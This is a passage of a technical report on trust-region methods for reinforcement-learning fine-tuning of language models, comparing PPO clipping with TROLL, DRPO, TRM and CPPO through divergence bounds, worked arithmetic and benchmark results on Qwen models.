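The total variation distance from the old distribution falls from 0.25 to 0.12. Pinsker's inequality limits it to about 0.16 for any projected distribution (my calculation).

TROLL applies this limit to the distribution used in the objective, not to the network's own output, which could still be far outside it. A second term in the objective pulls that output towards the projection, which discourages violations but doesn't rule them out. The projection is differentiable, so it still passes a gradient back to the network, whereas PPO drops the gradient of a clipped token.

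The next table compares how far a single token's probability can move before each rule takes effect. The figures are this report's own calculations and assume the other tokens' probabilities stay in the same proportion to one another.

| Rule | Rare token at 0.0000005 can rise to | A at 0.60 can fall to | Token at 0.99 can fall to |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.0000006 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Binary-TV, δ = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
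| Binary-KL, δ = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| TROLL, ε = 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.44 | 0.94 |

The two KL rules restrict a token that was nearly certain much more than PPO does, and a rare token much less. Under TROLL's limit, the rare token can become about 12,000 times as likely as it was.

### How much does TROLL miss by dropping the tail?

Along with the most likely tokens, up to 64 per position, TROLL always keeps the sampled one. It gives every dropped token the same tiny default probability. Becker and colleagues prove that the true divergence between two distributions is at most

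KL(kept) / γ + d·log(d / q_min)

where KL(kept) is the divergence computed from the shortened distributions, γ is a rescaling factor close to 1, d is the dropped probability, and q_min is the smallest probability in the second distribution. With d = 0.00001 and q_min at the smallest ordinary single-precision number, the last term is about 0.00076. A computed divergence of 0.05 then guarantees a true one below 0.0508.

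The proof assumes that both distributions have the same most likely tokens and drop the same total probability. A rare token that suddenly becomes likely breaks this assumption, but TROLL would probably still catch it in practice, because the token would enter the new policy's kept set while having almost no probability under the old one.

The bound also becomes useless at positions where the 64 tokens leave out a lot of probability. At a position like the running example, they leave out about 0.05, and the bound's last term exceeds 4, which is more than 80 times the limit (own arithmetic).

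### TROLL's gains over clipping

Becker and colleagues compared TROLL to clipping at ε = 0.2, using several ways of computing advantages. The table gives success rates on held-out mathematics problems. GSPO, Dr.GRPO and REINFORCE++ are related algorithms, and GSPO uses one ratio for a whole response.

| Algorithm | Qwen3-8B, clipping | Qwen3-8B, TROLL | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, clipping | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, TROLL |
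|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0% | 69.1% | 32.3% | 38.9% |
| Dr.GRPO | 65.3% | 67.4% | 33.1% | 38.9% |
| PPO | 60.2% | 71.5% | 32.4% | 35.3% |
| GSPO | 0.0% | 70.6% | 9.3% | 39.0% |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 72.8% | 32.3% | 38.0% |

TROLL did better than clipping in all ten comparisons, though GSPO's figures mainly reflect runs that diverged under clipping. A few exceptions appeared on other problem sets. For example, with Dr.GRPO on Qwen3-8B, clipping scored 54.9% on a wider collection of mathematics tests, compared with 54.6% for TROLL. On code generation, TROLL gained 7 to 18 percentage points across Qwen3 models of different sizes.

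TROLL and clipping intervened on roughly the same share of tokens, so TROLL's advantage did not come simply from restraining more of them. TROLL also worked better with larger batches, where later updates rely on older samples. But besides covering more of the vocabulary, it preserves the gradient beyond the limit and pulls the network back toward that limit, so its gains over clipping can't be credited to vocabulary coverage alone.

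TROLL and DPPO use the kept tokens differently, which may explain why TROLL does poorly with only 16 tokens while Binary and Top-20 give similar results in DPPO. In DPPO, the kept tokens help determine whether a gradient is on or off. TROLL uses them to form the distribution from which the objective takes its probabilities, so leaving out important tokens distorts the update itself.

### A penalty based on one token

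If much of TROLL's gain comes from correcting the policy instead of merely switching gradients off, a method that checks one token should be able to capture some of it. Yao and colleagues provide evidence for this with divergence regularized policy optimization (DRPO). It replaces DPPO's mask with a penalty, so the objective for each sampled token becomes

r·Â − (|Â| / 2δ)·μ(y)·(r − 1)²

If an update moves a token's probability further from its old value μ(y), the penalty multiplies the token's usual gradient by 1 − |π(y) − μ(y)|/δ, so the gradient shrinks to zero at the threshold δ and reverses beyond it. If the update moves the probability back toward μ(y), the factor is 1 + |π(y) − μ(y)|/δ.

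Yao and colleagues report setting the threshold to 12.5. If that number were δ, the factor would always stay between 0.92 and 1.08, because no probability can change by more than 1 (own arithmetic). The number is more likely a coefficient on the penalty.

In six settings with different models and numerical precisions, DRPO matched or beat the best accuracy of every baseline, including DPPO. A variant that applied the penalty only outside DPPO's threshold did about as well as the full method. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from pulling tokens back after they move past that threshold, which didn't require checking any unsampled token.

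Training with no trust region did well in some settings, and adding a mask or a ratio-based limit there could make results worse. In three of the six settings, however, performance without a trust region dropped during training, most clearly for Qwen3-4B-Base, whose accuracy fell from 0.25 to 0.17. Whether any check is necessary depends on the setting, so it is risky to judge a method's coverage from one successful run.

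### Few positions change much over a whole run

Comparing complete distributions before and after training is another way to look for hidden movement. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) compares Qwen2.5-32B with two models derived from it by reinforcement learning. One was trained with DAPO, which raises the upper clip limit and has no penalty for moving away from the base model. The other was trained with SimpleRL, which has stricter constraints. At each position in the trained models' answers to AIME problems, the paper measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the base and trained models' distributions.

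This divergence is the average of the KL divergences from each of the two distributions to their midpoint, and it ranges from 0 to about 0.69. Swapping B and C in the running example gives about 0.1 (own arithmetic), the value Meng and colleagues use to separate high from low divergence.

More than 83% of positions had near-zero divergence after DAPO, and more than 98% after SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given text, changed the distributions more broadly. Changes from reinforcement learning were largest on average near the start of a response, with a smaller rise towards the end. DAPO's changes occurred both where the base model's predictions had been uncertain and where they had been confident, while SimpleRL's were more concentrated where they had been uncertain.

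Where the distributions did change, training mostly moved probability among tokens that were already candidates and rarely promoted new ones. Top-20 would detect this kind of movement, but the sampled token's ratio could miss it.

These few changes account for most of the improvement. Meng and colleagues let the base model write answers but took the next token from the SimpleRL model at positions where the two models' predictions diverged strongly. Fewer than 40 effective substitutions per response, under 4% of its tokens, raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from about 8% to the trained model's 25%. When they did the reverse, fewer than 30 base-model tokens per response lowered the trained model's accuracy to about 8%.

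The comparison covers whole training runs, so it can't show how far a distribution moves during a single round of PPO. Probability could shift in one round and return in a later one. Meng and colleagues also usually cut off unlikely tokens before computing the divergence, which would hide movement among them. Still, if the probabilities of unchecked tokens had drifted steadily in one direction at most prefixes, training should have changed more than a small share of positions.

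In DAPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an upper clip limit of 1.2 left a larger share of positions almost unchanged than a limit of 1.28 did. Although the clip uses only the sampled tokens' ratios, tightening it made changes to the complete distributions less widespread over the run.

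## Is PPO's trust-region claim weaker for language models than for control?

Qi and colleagues argue that checking one ratio may be enough in classical reinforcement learning, where an agent chooses among a limited set of actions, but fails for language models. They say that the ratio depends strongly on the sampled token's starting probability, and that unlikely tokens make up a sizeable part of the distribution in a large vocabulary.

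The ratio's dependence on starting probability also occurs in policies with few actions. A policy with only two actions can lower one from 0.99 to 0.80 or raise one from 0.0001 to 0.01, the changes Qi and colleagues use to show that the ratio poorly measures how much a policy changes. A vocabulary only makes it more common to sample unlikely options.

Control researchers had also found the clip inadequate by 2019, when Wang and colleagues published *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, whose results are described earlier in this report. They also cite their earlier paper, *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization*, for the finding that changing the clip range changes the scale of the KL divergence. The clip therefore influences the whole distribution without limiting how far it can move.

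### Action counts in games and robotics

The Atari games among PPO's first test tasks have far fewer actions than a language model's vocabulary has tokens. They offer at most 18 actions, nine joystick positions with or without the fire button. Pong uses 6 of them and Breakout 4. Even with 18 equally likely actions, up to 0.89 of the probability can move among the other 17 while the sampled action's ratio stays at 1.

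A policy for a simulated robot outputs one number per motor, so the size of its action space is usually given as the number of dimensions. In MuJoCo, the physics simulator used in PPO's original robotics tests, this is 1 for the inverted pendulum, 3 for the one-legged Hopper, 6 for HalfCheetah and 17 for Humanoid. Each dimension can take any value in a range, so even the pendulum has more possible actions than a language model has tokens.

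PPO has also trained agents with large discrete action sets. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, had roughly 8,000 to 80,000 available actions at each step, depending on the character it played. It built each action from several smaller choices, such as what to do and which unit to target, so it didn't need one softmax over all of them. Its success shows that PPO can work with far more than a few dozen actions, but not that the clip kept the policy in a trust region.

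### Moving a Gaussian without changing the ratio

A policy for robot control usually draws each action from a Gaussian distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. PPO's ratio compares the new and old probability densities at the sampled action a. If σ stays fixed, the density at a depends only on the distance between a and the mean. The mean can therefore move from m to 2a − m, the same distance away on the other side of a, and the ratio will still be 1.

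This is a large change. For an action one σ from the mean, the mean moves by 2σ, which gives a KL divergence of (2σ)²/(2σ²) = 2 and a total variation of about 0.68. In a discrete policy with every ratio within 0.2 of 1, the KL divergence could not exceed about 0.02. With more dimensions the jump gets larger, because the sampled action differs from the mean in each of them. In d dimensions, the KL divergence averages 2d over draws of a (own arithmetic):

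| Task | Action dimensions | Average KL divergence after the jump | Average total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Swimmer, Reacher | 2 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Hopper | 3 | 6 | 0.82 |
| HalfCheetah, Walker2d | 6 | 12 | 0.95 |
| Humanoid | 17 | 34 | 0.999 |

In the worst case, PPO's check is about as incomplete for a robot with six action dimensions as for a language model that has sampled a token with probability 0.05.

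In one dimension, ordinary training is unlikely to move the mean from m to 2a − m. In small steps, the mean would have to pass through a, where the ratio peaks at about 1.65 if a is one σ from m. If the mean stays on its original side of a, keeping that ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 limits the mean's movement to about 0.20σ and the total variation to about 0.08. But in two or more dimensions, the mean can move around a circle centred on a while the ratio stays at 1 (own arithmetic).

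If σ is the same in every dimension, the sampled action's own gradient moves the mean straight towards a after a reward and straight away from it after a penalty, rather than around that circle. In the six-dimensional case, rewarding a typical action until its ratio reaches 1.2 gives a total variation of only about 0.03 (own arithmetic). As in a language model, larger hidden movements have to come from updates at other states, through the shared weights.

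The policy can also change its spread. Wang and colleagues prove that a Gaussian's KL divergence has no upper limit while the ratio is in range by shrinking σ towards zero and choosing a new mean that leaves the density at action a unchanged. Such a mean always exists because a narrower Gaussian has a higher peak, and its density falls to the old value at some distance from the new mean. If a is one standard deviation from the old mean, cutting σ to a tenth this way can give a KL divergence of about 124 and a total variation of about 0.9 (own arithmetic).

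In control, too, PPO restrains changes more tightly after an unlikely action than after a likely one, which is the fault that Qi and colleagues describe for vocabularies. Suppose the mean of a one-dimensional Gaussian policy moves towards a sampled action. If the action was 3σ from the mean, its ratio reaches 1.2 after a move of 0.06σ, when the total variation is only 0.02. If it was 1σ away, this takes a move of 0.20σ. If the action was at the mean, the mean can move 0.67σ away before the ratio falls to 0.8, and by then the total variation is 0.26 (own arithmetic).

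### A moved mean shows up in most draws

Control does have an advantage, because a Gaussian policy can't change the density of only a few actions. For a robot with six-dimensional actions, the policy has six means and perhaps six spreads. Moving the mean changes the density of nearly every action, so almost any action sampled from the old policy then has a ratio different from 1. A language model can move probability between two tokens without changing the probabilities of most others.

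The table compares how many draws would have a ratio outside 0.8 to 1.2 when the same amount of probability has moved. The Gaussian figures assume a fixed spread and hold for any number of dimensions (own arithmetic).

| Total variation | Gaussian policy | Draws outside the range | Language model | Draws outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Mean moves 0.25σ | 42% | A token with probability 0.1 loses nearly everything to a very rare one | 10% |
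| 0.25 | Mean moves 0.64σ | 76% | B and C swap | 35% |

A shift in probability between two rare tokens could go undetected indefinitely. In the running example, a given pair of rare tokens is sampled about once in a million draws. But even if all of one token's probability moved to the other, the total variation would be only 0.0000005.

Repeated sampling from the same prefix is more likely to detect large shifts in probability. Tokens that lose probability must have held at least as much as they lost, so if the total variation is 0.25, a draw from the old policy has at least a 25% chance of landing on a token that has become less likely (own arithmetic). However, language models are rarely sampled repeatedly from the same prefix, so this check is seldom available.

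Exact repeats of a state are rare in robotics too, because the same joint angles and velocities almost never recur. Draws from similar states can make up for this if the network moves the mean in much the same way in all of them. Similar prefixes may help a language model in the same way, but each draw usually provides less information. Qi and colleagues' contrast between vocabularies and classical tasks holds on this point, because one ratio gives PPO more information about a Gaussian than about a softmax over 100,000 tokens.

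### The guarantee is empty in both domains

A trust region matters because it comes with a guarantee that the new policy performs better than the old one. For control tasks, Qi and colleagues restate the classical form of that guarantee:

improvement ≥ estimated gain − 2ξγD² / (1 − γ)²

The estimated gain comes from old samples reweighted by their ratios. D is the largest total variation at any state, and ξ is the largest absolute advantage. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor γ. If the estimated gain exceeds the penalty, the new policy must be better.

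Language-model training normally doesn't discount rewards, so γ is 1 and the penalty would be infinite. Qi and colleagues therefore derive two versions for responses of at most T tokens, where ξ is now the largest absolute reward:

improvement ≥ estimated gain − 2ξT(T − 1)D²

improvement ≥ estimated gain − 4ξS

Here S is the expected sum of the total variation over all positions in a response.

Both penalties arise because the estimate adds up each token's r − 1, while the exact effect of a policy change on a response's probability is a product of all the token ratios. The error at position t is therefore the change in that token's ratio multiplied by the change in everything after it. On average |r − 1| is at most 2D, and the distribution over the remaining T − t tokens changes by at most 2(T − t)D in the same units. Multiplying these bounds and summing over all positions gives 2T(T − 1)D².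 For the version with S, Qi and colleagues replace 2(T − t)D with 2, the largest possible change in the remaining tokens' distribution.

The response length T plays the same role as 1/(1 − γ) in control, and the two quadratic penalties are identical when T = 1/(1 − γ). For example, the coefficient is 19,800 for both a control task with γ = 0.99 and a response of 100 tokens. It is much larger for a response of 16,384 tokens, the largest length in Qi and colleagues' experiments (own arithmetic).

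| | Control, γ = 0.99 | Text, T = 100 | Text, T = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of ξD² | 19,800 | 19,800 | about 537 million |
| Penalty if D = 0.1 | 198ξ | 198ξ | about 5.4 million ξ |
| Largest estimated gain if D = 0.1 | 20ξ | 20ξ | about 3,277ξ |
| D needed for any guarantee | below 0.0101 | below 0.0101 | below 0.000061 |

Even if PPO kept every action's ratio within 0.2 of 1, D could be as high as 0.1 for a discrete policy. In an ordinary control task, the penalty could then be about ten times the largest gain that could be estimated from the samples. Limiting the ratios alone would keep D below 0.0101 only if ε were about 0.02. For 16,384 tokens, ε would have to be about 0.00012 (own arithmetic).

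A Gaussian policy couldn't meet such a condition for any ε, because after any change in its mean or spread, the ratio approaches zero or infinity as actions get farther from the mean.

Qi and colleagues describe the version with S as tighter for long responses. With a total variation of 0.1 at each of 16,384 positions, its penalty is about 6,554ξ instead of 5.4 million ξ. But this version can never guarantee an improvement. The average of |r − 1| is twice the total variation, so the estimated gain is at most 2ξS, which is half the penalty of 4ξS (own arithmetic).

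PPO already lacks a strict trust-region guarantee in control tasks, so it doesn't lose one when applied to language models. It does get further from having one, far more because of response length than vocabulary size. The bounds depend on T, the number of tokens in the response, but not on the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A control task would need a discount factor γ of about 0.99994 to match a response of 16,384 tokens (own arithmetic).

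### Tighter bounds for long responses

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, try to make the guarantee usable for long responses. They call the classical bound acceptable for control tasks of about 100 steps but vacuous for language models. With responses of 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at every prefix, the bound allows an error of 1,677, though rewards range only from 0 to 1.

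With the same KL divergence of 0.0001 and only 100 steps, the bound still allows an error of 0.99, almost the entire range of rewards. That divergence is also about 200 times smaller than the maximum for a discrete policy with every ratio within 0.2 of 1 (own arithmetic). The classical bound is therefore barely acceptable for control, even under favourable assumptions.

Much of the classical bound's looseness comes from how it treats prefixes. A changed policy produces different prefixes, and the bound adds another D at every position to the possible shift in their distribution. If D is 0.005, the calculated shift passes 1 after 200 positions and exceeds 20 by the end of a 4,096-token response, although total variation cannot exceed 1. Li and colleagues derive several alternative bounds and use the smallest. The table gives their results for 4,096 tokens, assuming a maximum total variation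 of 0.005 at any prefix and a total variation of 0.05 between the old and new distributions over whole responses.

| Bound | Limit on the shift in prefixes | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Grows by D at each position | 839 |
| Coupling | The same, but never above 1 | 79.9 |
| Pinsker-marginal | Grows with the square root of the position | 24.7 |
| Mixed | Total variation between whole responses | 4.1 |

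The classical figure is 839 here, not 1,677, because the calculation uses the known total variation instead of inferring a larger one from the KL divergence.

The drop from 1,677 to 4.1 is a 409-fold improvement, and Li and colleagues call the result non-vacuous. But the estimated gain must exceed 4.1 to guarantee improvement, and no policy can improve a reward between 0 and 1 by more than 1.

### Masking whole responses

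All these bounds depend on the largest divergence between the old and new policies at any prefix. Li and colleagues point out that masking individual tokens can't reduce it. If the policies differ too much at some prefix, masking the token sampled there removes its term from the loss but leaves the policies just as different. This objection applies to both PPO's clip and DPPO's mask.

Their own method, Trust Region Masking (TRM), discards an entire response if the KL divergence between the old and current policies exceeds a threshold at any position. It stores the old policy's logits during sampling so that it can compute this divergence exactly over the full vocabulary. A discarded response contributes no gradient. Another version of the test uses the average divergence over the response.

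TRM's test detects hidden redistribution. Swapping the probabilities of B and C gives a KL divergence of about 0.45. Li and colleagues use a threshold of 0.05, so one such position would be enough to reject a response, even if the sampler drew A there.

Rejecting responses still doesn't provide a guarantee, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Their theorem requires the divergence to be small at every prefix the model could reach, including those missing from the batch. The mask rejects a response only when this condition has failed, and then the theorem no longer applies. Nobody could check the condition in full, because softmax gives every token some probability, so the reachable prefixes include every string of tokens up to the length limit.

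Li and colleagues give the mask two more modest uses. The share of responses it accepts indicates whether the condition is plausible, and they recommend keeping that share above 70%. The mask also makes the gradient less noisy by removing responses with extreme ratios.

They also offer a bound that doesn't need the condition to hold at every prefix. It starts with the estimated gain and subtracts the error limit on accepted responses, the rejection rate and the total variation between whole responses. With rewards between 0 and 1, accepted responses can't add more to the true reward than this total variation, so the estimated gain on them can't exceed the total variation plus the error limit. Subtracting all three terms therefore never leaves a positive number (own arithmetic). The bound limits how much worse the policy could become, but it can't show that the policy has improved.

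### What TRM costs

Li and colleagues say the exact calculation needs no extra inference, since sampling and training compute the logits anyway. But storing the logits takes a lot of memory, about 1.2 gigabytes for a 4,096-token response with Qwen3's vocabulary of 151,936 entries, at two bytes per logit (own arithmetic). Where this is impractical, they suggest estimates based on the sampled token's ratio r, such as ½(log r)². Like PPO's clipping, these estimates can miss changes in other tokens' probabilities, because they are zero whenever r is 1.

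TRM also rejects long responses more often, since each extra token is another chance to exceed the threshold. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding it, TRM accepts about 90% of responses at 1,000 tokens, 66% at 4,096 and 19% at 16,384. Accepting 70% of 16,384-token responses would require no more than about one violation in 46,000 tokens (own arithmetic). This is a drawback for reasoning tasks, where correct answers may need many steps. Li and colleagues propose length-neutral variants. The simplest averages |r − 1| over a response and rejects the response if the average exceeds a threshold, set between 0.03 and 0.10.

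Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with GRPO. They compared the average log-probability that the generating and training software gave to the same responses. With PPO's clip, the gap between the two grew and the score on the 2025 AIME worsened. With TRM, the gap stayed bounded, whether they applied a threshold of 0.05 to the maximum KL divergence or 0.001 to the average. When they doubled both thresholds, neither test kept training stable on its own, but the two together did. They show these results only as curves.

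### Why early tokens matter more

Mao and colleagues start from the same error term but ask how it is distributed along a response. If no prefix exceeds a total variation of ℓ, they show that the error is at most

4ξℓ Σ_t (T − t)·u_t

where u_t is the expected total variation at position t. The factor T − t is the number of tokens still to come. A change at the first token can affect every later prefix, while a change at the last token affects none. If the policy changes equally everywhere, the first 29% of the response accounts for half of this limit (own arithmetic).

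PPO's clip range and DPPO's threshold are the same at every position, so neither takes this into account. Mao and colleagues' alternative, Cumulative Prefix-divergence Policy Optimization (CPPO), changes DPPO's mask in two ways. Its threshold starts at δ and rises gradually to δ/0.8 at the end of the response. CPPO also keeps a running total of divergence along the prefix and lowers the threshold for the tokens that follow if the weighted average so far exceeds a budget δ_b.

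For one of their models, the per-token limit δ is 0.15 and the budget δ_b is 0.015 per token. Suppose each of the first ten tokens has a total variation of 0.02. Their sum is 0.20, which exceeds the ten-token budget of 0.15 by 0.05, so the limit at the eleventh token falls from 0.15 to about 0.10. If each had a total variation of 0.03, the limit would fall to about zero (own arithmetic, treating the early weights as 1). CPPO would then mask any update that pushed the eleventh token's ratio further from 1, even if that token's distribution had barely changed.

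These settings reduce the quadratic penalty by a factor of eight compared with a uniform threshold of 0.15. For a response of 8,000 tokens, the penalty falls from about 2.9 million ξ to about 360,000 ξ (own arithmetic). The theorem also assumes that the policies meet both limits. Masking the gradient doesn't ensure this, so the bound supports the choice of where to be strict but isn't guaranteed to hold for CPPO.

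The threshold schedule follows the theory only roughly. The threshold loosens by a quarter over the response, while the factor T − t falls from T − 1 to zero.

Mao and colleagues compared CPPO with several other methods, including both forms of TRM. The table gives the best average score, in per cent, on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME problems over the same number of training steps. All the models are from the Qwen3 family.

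| Model | CPPO | DPPO | GRPO | CISPO | TRM, average | TRM, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 31.88 | 28.19 | 27.91 | 28.82 | 26.87 | 25.21 |
| 1.7B-Base | 12.78 | 10.90 | 8.89 | 11.87 | 11.70 | 9.72 |
| 8B-Base | 31.11 | 28.89 | 23.96 | 29.58 | 27.98 | 26.73 |
| 30B-A3B-Base | 54.79 | 49.23 | 38.19 | collapsed | 48.96 | 20.27 |

CPPO scored highest on all four models. It used the same approximate divergence and base threshold as DPPO, so the gain came from distributing the limits differently along the response. Shuffling the position-dependent thresholds within each response made the results worse, which suggests that their order matters. Replacing the 20-token approximation with the sampled-token shift again made little difference, so in these runs, where in the response the policy was restricted mattered more than how much of the vocabulary was checked.

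TRM's maximum test follows the theory more closely than its average test, but it did much worse than GRPO on the largest model, the only one trained with responses of up to 16,000 tokens. Its bias against long responses could explain this, although Mao and colleagues don't report the acceptance rates needed to confirm it. The average test, whose rejection rate should depend less on length, did better on that model and nearly matched DPPO.

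### Certificate or stabiliser?

PPO's clip can't prove that the new policy is close enough to the old one to be an improvement. It may still stabilise training by making damaging updates less likely. It can do this even if large policy changes remain possible in principle, as long as they seldom happen in training.

TRPO doesn't supply a usable certificate either, because in practice it limits the average KL divergence, while the guarantee depends on the maximum.

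There is strong evidence that the clip stabilises training in control. On PPO's original robotics tasks, training with no clip or penalty did worse than a random policy. Liu adds some theoretical support by proving that if the objective also penalises changes in the ratio, its optimum can lie inside the clip range even when an action's advantage always has the same sign. This requires that the resulting probabilities can still sum to one. GRPO's usual penalty, on distance from a reference model, doesn't have this effect.

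The evidence for language models is more mixed, partly because of a mismatch between the generating and training software, which has little to do with vocabulary size. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many subnetworks, so a tiny rounding difference can select different subnetworks and drastically change a token's probability. If the generating software gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the training software gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900 before any training step. If the advantage is also negative, PPO does not clip the gradient, because the token counts as a bad action that has become too likely, and the ratio makes that gradient 900 times as large. Li and colleagues describe this failure, but their example reverses the two probabilities, which would give a ratio of about 0.001.

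Their finding that clipping made training less stable also seems to conflict with Qi and colleagues' experiments, in which methods without any mask collapsed. The two groups used different models and problems, and neither isolated the cause of the disagreement.

Mao and colleagues' results are consistent with the idea that GRPO's clip stabilises training but holds back learning where training is already stable. CISPO, which has no mask, scored higher than GRPO on the three smaller models. On the largest, CISPO collapsed partway through training, while GRPO still produced a usable model by the end.
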